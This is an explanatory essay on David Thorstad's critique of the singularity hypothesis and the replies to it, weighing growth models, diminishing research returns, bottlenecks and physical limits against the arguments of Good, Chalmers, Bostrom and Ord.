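# David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis" and the replies to it

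## The intelligence explosion argument from Good to Bostrom, and Thorstad's objections to its logic

David Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who works on bounded rationality (what it is reasonable for people with limited time and brainpower to do) and on longtermism, the view that making the far future go well is among the most important things anyone can do now. His work on longtermism includes a critique of the singularity hypothesis, the claim that AI systems will learn to improve their own intelligence at an accelerating rate, and will soon be so much more intelligent than people that they cause a sharp break in human history. Thorstad concludes that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect this. He does not call it physically impossible, and he grants for the sake of argument that machines may get near human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that advocates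 expect to follow.

The work goes back to about 2021, when Thorstad was a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In an October 2025 podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he recalled that he wanted to answer the most extreme worries about AI. He picked the singularity hypothesis because two excellent philosophers, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, had defended it in print, though he thought its popularity was already fading a little. The institute issued Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) as a working paper that November. In it he called the growth assumptions "implausible" and the case for them "surprisingly thin". By May 2024, when the journal *Philosophical Studies* published Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he had softened the wording. He now called the assumptions "undersupported",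 changed "very low credence" to "low credence", and added that others may disagree with his remark that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial. "Undersupported" suits his argument better, because most of the paper assesses what other people have written about the hypothesis. He also retold the paper in six posts on his blog, Reflective Altruism, and had finished the series by the time of his *Blog update* (2024) that December.

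### Good's machine and Thorstad's three-part definition

The argument starts with the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1966 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", a line Chalmers (2010) quotes in *The Singularity*.

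Good gives a reason to expect each machine to be better than the one before. But an explosion also requires each machine to be better by a certain amount and to arrive by a certain date, and he gives no reason to expect either.

Thorstad takes his definition from a 2012 anthology edited by Eden and colleagues. They define a singularity hypothesis as the claim that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will end in a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad's quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which grows by recursive self-improvement, with each generation of AI systems helping to build a better one. The discontinuity comes when human destiny lies with machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Loosemore and Goertzel, two defenders of the idea, set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level.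 Chalmers requires a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Many earlier critics objected that "intelligence" does not name any single measurable thing. Thorstad has some sympathy with this objection but thinks it does little to weaken the argument. Crediting Chalmers, he told Into AI Safety that one can combine a hundred IQ tests, school exams and reasoning benchmarks and predict that machines' scores on the combination will explode. People frightened by that prediction will not be much reassured to hear that the combined score isn't really intelligence.

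### Fast growth and lasting growth

The strength of the claim that growth will accelerate depends on the growth curve. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the yearly amounts increase but the percentage rate stays constant. Thorstad points out that exponential growth can be slow. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold gain in intelligence takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes twenty.

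Most advocates have therefore had faster growth in mind. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate itself rises, and the quantity approaches infinity at a finite date. Thorstad's example is the model in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity about three days later, at 18 months. Bostrom also sorts possible "takeoffs" by speed. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, and a moderate one takes months or years. He thinks it highly likely that the real one will be fast or moderate.

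Growth may also be logistic, which looks exponential at first but later levels off. The two are hard to tell apart early on. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and some economic models describe the growth over much of the century as exponential or even hyperbolic. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued hyperbolic growth would make the population infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that advocates of the singularity hypothesis can't rely on rapid growth today, even if it is hyperbolic. They must also show that it will last while intelligence grows by many orders of magnitude. The population example doesn't show that growth in machine intelligence will slow, since what slowed human population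 growth may have no counterpart in machines. But it is enough for Thorstad's purpose, which is only to show that fast growth now doesn't imply fast growth later.

A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, questioned whether growth has to be sustained at all. Responding to *Summary*, a digest of the paper, the commenter asked where the word "sustained" had come from and why an intelligence explosion should need to last more than a few days. A defender of the paper answered that the requirement follows from the discontinuity the hypothesis claims. Accelerating growth that soon stops gives something like population growth from 1800 to 2000, which is impressive but hardly comparable to crossing the event horizon of a black hole. One could instead posit a few sudden leaps to superintelligence, but that is harder to defend and gives up on recursive self-improvement,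 the classic ground for the hypothesis. The commenter was not satisfied, holding that the break in history comes when humans stop being the smartest agents and lose control of their own fate, whatever the growth curve does afterwards.

Part of this is confusion about time. "Sustained" has to mean sustained over many doublings, and on Bostrom's curve ten doublings fit into a year and a half, so Thorstad's definition doesn't rule out a short explosion. The rest is a real disagreement. If people could lose control to machines only somewhat more capable than they are, then the thousandfold gain doesn't matter, at least for safety. Thorstad would say that this changes the subject to a weaker claim, and by the 2012 definition he is right.

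### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers set out Good's reasoning in numbered premises so that anyone who doubts the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He qualifies each claim with "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

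Good's argument supports the step from AI+ to AI++. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than its makers, builds a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent again, and so on. To keep the steps from shrinking, Chalmers needs to assume that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If the thesis holds, forty-nine steps of 10 percent give more than a hundredfold gain. Chalmers also describes how it might fail. A 10 percent gain might lead to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if that series continued forever, the total gain would be about 21 percent.

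So much depends on the thesis, and Chalmers defends it in a few lines. He expects a 10 percent gain to lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10 percent. He also argues that small differences in design capacity among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design, since Alan Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance.

Thorstad calls this the observational argument and objects first that it rests on a single observation, which can't show how returns change over time. That observation also comes from the early days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy ideas, so a skeptic can agree that returns were high in Turing's day and still expect them to fall. His second objection is that Chalmers switches between intelligence and the ability to design things. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more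 intelligent than he was but could not have designed what he designed, so the example is a poor guide to the effects of greater intelligence. Framing the whole argument in terms of design ability doesn't help, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. The argument also treats the gap between Turing and an average person as small, when the computer is fairly good evidence that it was large.

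As criticism of the Turing example this all seems right. Against the article around it, the two complaints fare differently.

Chalmers calls diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to a singularity. His argument needs the proportionality thesis to hold only for a limited number of generations, say a hundred, if that many are enough to reach superintelligence. But Thorstad asks only for evidence that returns hold up through many rounds of self-improvement, and one case from the early history of computing is far from enough evidence for a hundred rounds, or even forty-nine. Chalmers returned to the issue in *The Singularity: A Reply*, which responds to 26 commentaries on his article. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever-smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answers that his argument stipulates a minimum size for each step, so the formal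 objection fails, but he grants that one may question whether each step will really happen, as Thorstad does.

The objection about design ability is less damaging. Chalmers himself noted that more intelligent systems need not be better designers, and he offers a version of the argument that replaces intelligence with programming ability. He says it is not unreasonable to think that people can create systems that program better than people do, that those systems can create still better programmers, and that various reasoning abilities will rise along with programming ability. Since programming ability is itself a kind of design ability, Thorstad's point about Turing's machines doesn't apply to this version. The worry about the long run still applies, because nobody has shown that gains in programming ability would stay proportionate for forty-nine generations either.

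Thorstad's reply to Chalmers's article leaves two of its points unanswered. First, Chalmers writes that even if intelligence levels off, a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion. Thorstad's discussion of the observational argument doesn't address this. Second, Chalmers defines "soon after" as within decades, and he uses the term "singularity" whether or not anything grows to infinity. Thorstad considers a doubling every two years too slow for an explosion, but it gives a thousandfold gain in twenty years, which fits Chalmers's timetable. Chalmers therefore doesn't need hyperbolic growth. He still needs sustained exponential growth, which is a strong assumption, but the most startling numbers in Thorstad's paper are Bostrom's.

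Chalmers and Thorstad also disagree less than the title of Thorstad's paper suggests, and a reader could accept both of their conclusions. Chalmers claims a prima facie case for the hypothesis and says that people should take it very seriously, while Thorstad says that it would be inappropriate to place substantial confidence in it.

### Bostrom's formula and his five scenarios

Bostrom divides the problem into effort and difficulty. Optimization power is his term for the design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The formula is a fraction:

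rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom assumes that the system works on its own improvement, so that optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to *I*, which is exponential growth, possibly at a modest percentage. To get hyperbolic growth, he also assumes that recalcitrance falls as the system improves, equaling 1/*I*. Dividing by 1/*I* means multiplying by *I*, so the rate is now proportional to the square of intelligence. A system that is twice as intelligent improves four times as fast but has only twice as far to go to its next doubling. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit into a finite time.

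Bostrom assumes that improvement gets easier as it goes along, with recalcitrance falling as 1/*I*. He bases this on Moore's law, the historical doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, but Thorstad thinks Bostrom misreads the record. Bostrom also gives five separate reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad thinks three of them describe developments that may well happen but would fall well short of an explosion.

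Bostrom's first possible source of rapid gains is brain emulation. If the first human-level AI is a computer copy of a human brain, building it may be very hard, but quick improvements will follow. Engineers could simplify the neural detail so that the copy runs faster, or copy other people's brains as well. Thorstad agrees, but asks why the gains should continue once the easy ones are gone. Bostrom concedes that returns may soon diminish. The second source is more data. A system that has learned from a small database would improve if it learned from the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has brought us only limited gains. The third source is more and faster hardware, but decades of hardware improvements have not produced astronomical gains in intelligence.

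Thorstad thinks the remaining two scenarios only restate the hope. In one, a single software insight, perhaps from a lone programmer in a basement, produces superintelligence all at once. In the other, general reasoning comes to drive most of AI systems' progress, and the systems apply it to improving themselves. He says that both are possible but that Bostrom has given no evidence that either is likely.

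The sorting is hard to fault on emulation and hardware. A participant in a reading group on Bostrom's book at LessWrong, a forum with many members who worry about AI, took much the same view in the discussion *Superintelligence 6*, saying that the case for a faster takeoff was weak and that stocks of unused hardware or reading matter could give a boost only once, if people had not used them up already. The Library of Congress reply is weaker. Humanity has the library only in the sense that someone has read each part of it. No one person has read it all, so the human record is a poor guide to what a single mind could do with all of it. But Thorstad strictly needs to show only that the library gives no reason to expect superintelligence, and this objection doesn't supply one.

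*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) to another critic of Bostrom, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, addresses how literally to take the equations. It reports that Bostrom described them as "intended for illustration only" and warned, right beside the 18-month figure, that the assumptions behind it would break down as the system neared the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. So the infinity at 18 months was not a forecast, and Thorstad makes the hypothesis look more extreme than Bostrom's text does when he uses that curve to measure how much the hypothesis assumes. But if the equations only illustrate a possibility, they are no evidence for Bostrom's actual forecast, which is a takeoff within years at most.

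The bigger gap in Thorstad's treatment concerns optimization power, the numerator in Bostrom's equation. His classification deals almost entirely with recalcitrance. The LessWrong participant thought that the argument for fast growth had to rest on a huge increase in optimization power, and took this to be what Bostrom intended. Thorstad files the scenario about general reasoning under low recalcitrance and finds it empty, but it mostly describes a new supply of effort, with machines taking over the research that people used to do. He gives that supply only a few lines, where he observes that if optimization power grows in step with intelligence, growth is at most exponential unless recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance rises, growth will be slower, by an amount that depends on how quickly AI research gets harder.

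## Thorstad's five reasons for doubt and the evidence behind them

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence could grow as fast and for as long as the singularity hypothesis claims. One is that research gets harder as it goes on. He gives these reasons before discussing Chalmers and Bostrom because they affect how strong an argument for the hypothesis has to be.

### Extraordinary claims

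Thorstad begins with the old rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By an extraordinary claim he means one with a low prior probability, or one that was unlikely before anyone looked at the evidence. The rule then follows from probability theory. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis one chance in a thousand, then meets evidence that is a hundred times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. That evidence is strong by most standards, but it raises the probability to only about 9 percent. Thorstad therefore asks for "many excellent reasons" rather than a few suggestive considerations.

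This assumes that the prior is low, but defenders of the hypothesis usually reply that history suggests otherwise. They often cite David Roodman's 2020 work, which treats long-run economic growth as hyperbolic. If it is, further acceleration would continue an old pattern. A post on the Progress Forum, *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, similarly treats slower growth as the historical aberration.

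Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI made this reply in the comments on *Summary*, writing that accelerating growth had been the norm for most of human history. Thorstad called such claims "deeply misleading". He argued that the economy has moved from slower to faster modes of growth, but that growth within each mode has been exponential at best, meaning that it had a constant percentage rate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that this sounds very similar to saying that growth has accelerated over time.

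Greenblatt seems right, since a percentage growth rate that rises in steps is still rising. But economic history is a poor guide to how long an acceleration will last. Greenblatt himself thinks population growth was probably the main driver of the long acceleration, and population growth has since slowed. World output could also grow tenfold without any machine becoming a thousand times more intelligent than a person. So the historical record makes a burst of faster growth less surprising than Thorstad allows, but it is weak evidence that machine intelligence will grow a thousandfold.

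Another commenter asked what evidence, short of an intelligence explosion, would satisfy Thorstad. A reasonable answer would be measurements showing that progress per unit of research effort does not fall as a technology improves. Economists have measured this in other fields, and most of their measurements show that it does fall.

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish are easy to catch because they are near the surface and not very clever. The ones that remain are deeper and warier, and each catch takes longer. This is fishing-out, and it lowers research productivity, meaning the progress obtained per unit of effort. (Thorstad's paper words the definition the wrong way round, as the effort needed for a given amount of progress, but his argument uses the normal sense.)

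In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculate research productivity by dividing a growth rate by the number of researchers. If this ratio stays constant, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing exponentially forever. Bloom and colleagues remark that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

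Thorstad's starkest example is drug research. In the 1950s the US Food and Drug Administration approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s it approved less than one. Scannell, whose 2012 study with colleagues is Thorstad's source, later put the fall at roughly a hundredfold in an essay for the OECD. This trend is called Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. Over the same period some of the tools of drug research improved enormously, with DNA sequencing improving even faster than computer chips. The trend is therefore evidence against the view that better tools guarantee faster results. But the cost of a drug also depends on how much testing regulators require, which is unrelated to how many good drugs remain to be found.

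The farming example is less clear. Thorstad says that developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 percent. If so, research productivity fell by almost half. He cites *A Meta-Analysis of Rates of Return to Agricultural R&D* (Alston, Chan-Kang and colleagues, 2000), which does report a 61 percent rise in public spending in 22 developed countries. It also notes a marked shift towards private research, which these figures leave out, so total effort probably rose by more.

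But in the report Thorstad cites, Alston and colleagues collected 292 studies of the economic benefits of agricultural research and found no evidence that its rate of return had declined over time. This is compatible with research getting harder, because a 1 percent improvement in yields is worth more money when the harvest is bigger. Bloom and colleagues give Thorstad better support. They find that research productivity for corn, soybeans and wheat fell by between 3 and 10 percent a year from 1969 to 2009, though for cotton one of their two measures rose.

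Computer chips matter most for this debate, since AI runs on them. Moore's law amounts to growth of about 35 percent a year in the number of transistors on a chip. In the published version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of dozens of chip companies and equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers. That number rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept growing at about the same rate, so research productivity must have fallen by the same factor. The size of the fall depends on whose research they count. It is eightfold on their most conservative measure and 352-fold if they count only Intel and AMD.

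The eighteenfold figure covers a period in which chips improved enormously. Bloom and colleagues find that, of the cases they compare, returns to research diminish least in semiconductors, where research productivity falls by about 0.2 percent for every 1 percent improvement in chips. Each doubling therefore makes research about 13 percent less productive, and a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, leaves it about a quarter as productive. In the US economy as a whole, a single doubling of productivity would make research about 90 percent less productive. Thorstad warns that even a small decline becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement. For chips, though, a fourfold increase in research effort would make up for the decline over ten doublings.

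In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute that research is getting less productive. They matched patents to all US firms with employees and found that patents per dollar of research spending had risen since the 1970s, as had measures adjusted for patent quality. But the growth that firms achieved for reasons other than their own patents had declined. If Fort and colleagues are right, part of the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured may come from regulation, market structure or weaker spillovers between firms, and these need not hold back AI research. This criticism applies less to the chip figures than to the figures for the whole economy, because the chip figures measure technical progress directly, by counting transistors. It also matters little to Thorstad's argument whether ideas become rarer or only less useful, since each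 doubling takes more effort either way.

Thorstad grants that machines might escape part of the problem, because human researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new, and AI systems are good at handling large amounts of knowledge. But he argues that fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents", because any sensible researcher, human or machine, will make disproportionately many of the easy discoveries early on and then have to look for harder ones.

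This seems right, and even writers who take explosive growth seriously, such as Roodman, build falling research productivity into their models. But the point concerns only how much a given amount of effort achieves, not how much effort machines could supply. In some models, machines supply enough for progress to accelerate anyway. Thorstad wrote in the comments on *Summary* that diminishing returns are obviously not a decisive obstacle, since one can always assume stronger growth to offset them, but he wants a good argument for that assumption.

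### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a step that nobody can speed up and that therefore limits the speed of the whole process. Thorstad takes his example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Suppose that a computation takes 100 hours, and that engineers can speed up steps that take 90 of those hours but can do nothing about the other 10. If they make the 90 hours' worth of steps *s* times faster, then:

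overall speedup = 100 / (10 + 90/*s*)

With *s* = 10, the job takes 19 hours, about five times faster overall. With *s* = 100, it takes 10.9 hours, about nine times faster. Even if the 90 hours shrink to nothing, the other 10 remain, so the job never gets more than ten times faster. Thorstad speaks of nine-tenths of the component processes, but the overall speedup depends on their share of the running time.

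In AI research, the 10 hours that are hard to shorten might be physical work. Better hardware requires mines, factories, equipment and a lot of energy, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Software might also be a bottleneck if today's algorithms are already close to the best possible, though he doesn't estimate how close they are.

But a tenfold cap still allows rapid progress. Suppose that human researchers double some AI capability every two years, and that AI researchers do the same work ten times faster. The doubling time falls to about ten weeks, and if later doublings are no harder than earlier ones, a thousandfold improvement takes two years. Such a cap rules out growth to infinity and a takeoff within days, but not a takeoff within a few years. This arithmetic supports Thorstad's claim, in his discussion of bottlenecks,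 that they will slow self-improvement, but not the claim in his summary that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion.

Some readers of *Summary* thought that even this overstates how much bottlenecks matter. One pointed out that AI developers can often replace one input with another. If they run short of data, they can write algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to produce more. This is a good objection to the 100-hour example, which assumes that the slow steps always take 10 hours. But it is stronger for inputs to software than for factories and power stations, because software can reduce the need for them but can't replace them.

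Another reader argued that intelligent systems find ways around bottlenecks, and asked why bottlenecks hadn't stopped computers from becoming superhuman at chess and Go. This objection is less convincing, because computers needed decades of exponentially growing computing power to reach that level. Thorstad also says only that bottlenecks slow progress, not that they rule out superhuman performance.

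### Physical limits

Thorstad's next reason is that rapid growth eventually runs into finite resources and the laws of physics. His example is again Moore's law. Packing more transistors into the same area means pushing more energy through it, and too much energy overheats the chip. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. The best transistors he describes are only about ten atoms wide, and at that size they become hard to make and quantum effects may interfere with them. He reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and that most of the others think it already has. But Bloom and colleagues observed in 2017 that there always seems to be some discussion of Moore's law slowing down.

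Nobody in this debate denies that there are limits, and Bostrom mentioned them himself. The important question is how far away they are. The end of Moore's law wouldn't answer it, because developers can also buy more chips, design them differently or write better software. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics evidently allows a good deal of intelligence for very little energy. We don't know whether it allows a thousand times more, and Thorstad doesn't try to estimate it.

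The argument from physical limits also overlaps with the fishing-out argument. Heat, cost and the size of atoms presumably explain much of the decline in the productivity of chip research, so one shouldn't count the chip industry's troubles as independent evidence for both.

### Intelligence and computing power

Even if computing power keeps growing exponentially, intelligence may grow more slowly. Thorstad relies on a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who compared computing power with performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In every field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly.

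But whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Every additional 400 points between two players multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so a program 400 points ahead should score ten points for every one its opponent scores, and a program 800 points ahead should score a hundred. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent.

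Thorstad invites critics to supply measures that show exponential growth. The odds of winning a chess game would be such a measure, but citing it would prove little, because a change of scale can turn any straight line into an exponential curve. Some other measures, such as percentage accuracy, can't grow exponentially for long, however good the system gets, because they can't go above 100. The debate needs a measure of how much faster a better AI system can improve AI, and neither chess ratings nor weather forecasts provide one. The survey does show that equal steps on these scales take ever larger amounts of computing power, which could make progress expensive whether it is called linear or exponential.

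Thorstad also cites research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors shrink as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). He says that, on the leading estimates, the improvement is less than proportional to the inputs. The same difficulty arises here, because predicting text well and doing research well are different abilities, and nobody knows how to convert a gain in one into a gain in the other.

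Thorstad has another argument that doesn't depend on test scores. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible. He says anyone who accepts it must explain what "intelligent" means here, and why a further gain of a few orders of magnitude would give machines godlike powers. If intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, he argues, then exponential growth in intelligence requires hardware to grow faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth requires hardware to grow faster still.

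The 33-million figure is a good argument against strict proportionality, but Thorstad's conclusion about exponential growth doesn't follow. If intelligence grew with the square root of hardware, for example, a hundred times more hardware would give ten times more intelligence. With hardware doubling every two years, intelligence would still grow exponentially, doubling every four. Thorstad's conclusion does hold if intelligence grows with the logarithm of hardware, but that is a much stronger assumption. Part of his evidence for it is the chess and Go results, which form straight lines because they are measured on the Elo scale.

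### Bostrom's reading of Moore's law

This matters for Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, which gives him his hyperbolic curve. He supposes that a system doubles in capacity every 18 months while the effort to improve it stays roughly constant, a rate he says would be roughly in line with Moore's law combined with software advances. If the same effort produces ever larger improvements, each unit of improvement must be getting easier.

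Thorstad replies that the effort behind hardware progress wasn't constant, since chip research grew eighteenfold, and that doubling hardware doesn't double intelligence. He concludes that the historical record suggests rising recalcitrance, meaning that further improvements get harder to make, and that growth would be slower than exponential on Bostrom's own model.

He is right about the effort, but correcting for it changes the result much less than he thinks. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement, while the eighteenfold increase is in the effort needed for one more doubling, and later doublings contain far more units. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three millionfold between 1971 and 2014, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of more than 150,000. If one keeps the rest of Bostrom's model but replaces constant effort with the figures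 from Bloom and colleagues, each doubling takes about 57 percent as long as the one before, instead of 50 percent, and the curve still goes to infinity in finite time.

So Thorstad's case against Bostrom's curve depends on his other point, that intelligence lags behind hardware, and it has to lag far behind. If intelligence grows with the square root of hardware, each doubling of intelligence still takes only about two-thirds as long as the last. If it grows with the logarithm, growth slows down, as Thorstad says. These calculations keep Bostrom's assumption that research effort grows in step with intelligence. That assumption is generous to Bostrom, because chip companies spend much of their research money on equipment and materials, and a more intelligent machine doesn't automatically have more of those.

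## Replies from AI-risk writers: acceleration despite diminishing returns, and a weaker hypothesis

In the second post of his blog series, Thorstad wrote that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, "the pace of doubling will steadily slow", even once AI systems do all the research. A commenter on the EA Forum, responding to *Summary*, called this wrong but noted that the paper itself avoids the mistake. The commenter wrote that in many coherent models, the supply of AI research grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. This is the most important reply to Thorstad because it accepts his evidence that research gets harder but denies that a slowdown follows.

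### How progress can speed up while research gets harder

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to explain economic growth. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the version for AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If *A* is the level of a technology and *S* is the research effort going into it, then:

growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

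The constant α sets the overall speed. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. It is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes fishing-out, and a larger β means that research productivity falls faster as the technology improves. If *S* stays fixed and β is above zero, growth slows, and Thorstad's sentence is true.

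But *S* doesn't stay fixed if AI systems do the research. Suppose *A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research that AI systems can do on a given stock of computers. Doubling *A* then doubles the research workforce, so *S* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. Writers on the subject often put this as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β is the returns to research, or roughly the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Ord uses the letter *r* for 1 + λ − β, but that also exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.)

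Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If β = 0.5, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are available to do it. The doublings therefore take 12 months, then 8.5, then 6. Ten of them, a thousandfold improvement, take about 40 months, and mathematically the curve reaches infinity soon afterwards. If β = 2, each doubling needs four times as much research while the workforce only doubles, so each takes twice as long as the one before. The first three take 12, 24 and 48 months, and ten take more than a thousand years.

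Research gets harder whether progress speeds up or slows down. Most of what Thorstad offers under that heading is evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, which can't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down. That requires knowing how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The model also avoids the problem of measuring intelligence, because *A* measures only efficiency. Ord points out that it therefore models a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since the systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. The EA Forum commenter likewise thought that the strongest arguments rely on the falling price of research labour, with intelligence rising as a result.

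A model that predicts a million-fold increase in research labour doesn't by itself predict the vastly superhuman agents of Thorstad's definition. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of AI system better than people at everything, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

### What the chip figures imply

Thorstad's own chip evidence supports acceleration. The eighteenfold rise in research effort is a little over four doublings, and transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same period, or about five times for every doubling of effort. That gives an *r* of about 5, or a β of about 0.2 if λ = 1. This estimate is calculated from the historical chip figures, and nobody measured *r* for AI this way, but it agrees with the rate of productivity decline that Bloom and colleagues find in chip research.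 Even their most pessimistic count, for Intel and AMD alone, gives an *r* of about 2.5.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the general test: in the conventional model, the feedback loop explodes if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort behind them. The US economy as a whole would fail a test of this kind, since the figures from Bloom and colleagues give an *r* of only about 0.3.

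Chips are still a misleading guide. The model assumes that an improvement in the technology immediately supplies more researchers, but a better chip design supplies none until the chips are made and installed. Ord notes that Moore's law has also needed growing amounts of capital, and that there are practical limits to how quickly a new generation of chips can be produced. A vast workforce of AI chip designers might spend much of its time waiting for factories. The argument is usually about software because better software can run on existing computers, and we can't infer *r* for software from an *r* of 5 for chips.

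*Rebooting the Singularity*, by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University, and Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, defends the hypothesis against Thorstad and other critics. It assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research. A commenter on the EA Forum objected that two human researchers bring different ideas and training to a project, while two copies of an AI system are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of Ava, a hypothetical talented engineer at a top AI lab, could retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a lab that keeps hiring has to settle for less and less talented people. The commenter accepted this for a couple of copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory".

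How much this matters depends on the size of *r*. Suppose doubling the efficiency of AI software raises useful research effort by only 41 percent, a factor of the square root of two. This halves the effective value of *r*. Growth still accelerates if *r* was 5, but slows down if it was 1.5. Nobody has run a lab staffed by thousands of copies of one engineer, so neither side has much evidence for its answer.

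### The time each round takes

In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential is hyperbolic. Ord shows that this comes from treating self-improvement as continuous. In practice it comes in rounds, because a new system must be designed, trained and tested before it can help with the next one. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any period, so growth can't reach infinity in that period, however large the gain from each round.

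Some rounds can take only seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the software tools around it, but improving the main stage of a model's training takes months, and inventing a successor to today's best chip-printing machines takes decades. Ord finds it very unlikely that these times can shrink towards zero. He thinks a full explosion might start from the exponential growth that human researchers produce, speed up as AI takes over their work, settle into a faster exponential and then level off.

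This is an objection to infinite growth, but a much weaker one to a thousandfold gain. If β = 0.5, each round brings one doubling and no round can last less than three months, the first ten doublings take about 49 months instead of 40. In another example from Ord, a quantity grows by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on. It never becomes infinite, but the curve he fits to it rises more than a thousandfold in a year.

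Ord's other main result helps Thorstad. Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from returns over a limited stretch, because returns might rise or fall later. Thorstad made much the same complaint about Chalmers and the Turing example. An estimate of *r* above 1 is much better evidence than one anecdote about Turing, but it still describes only the measured range.

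### One reason among five

Jaime Sevilla made this kind of argument in May 2024, in the comments on *Summary*. He cited work by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) showing that hyperbolic growth can arise despite strong diminishing returns to innovation. He also suspected Thorstad of conflating a fast takeoff with a slower one that is still hyperbolic. Thorstad answered that diminishing returns were only one of his five reasons for doubt, and that the case for the hypothesis had to be strong enough to overcome all five.

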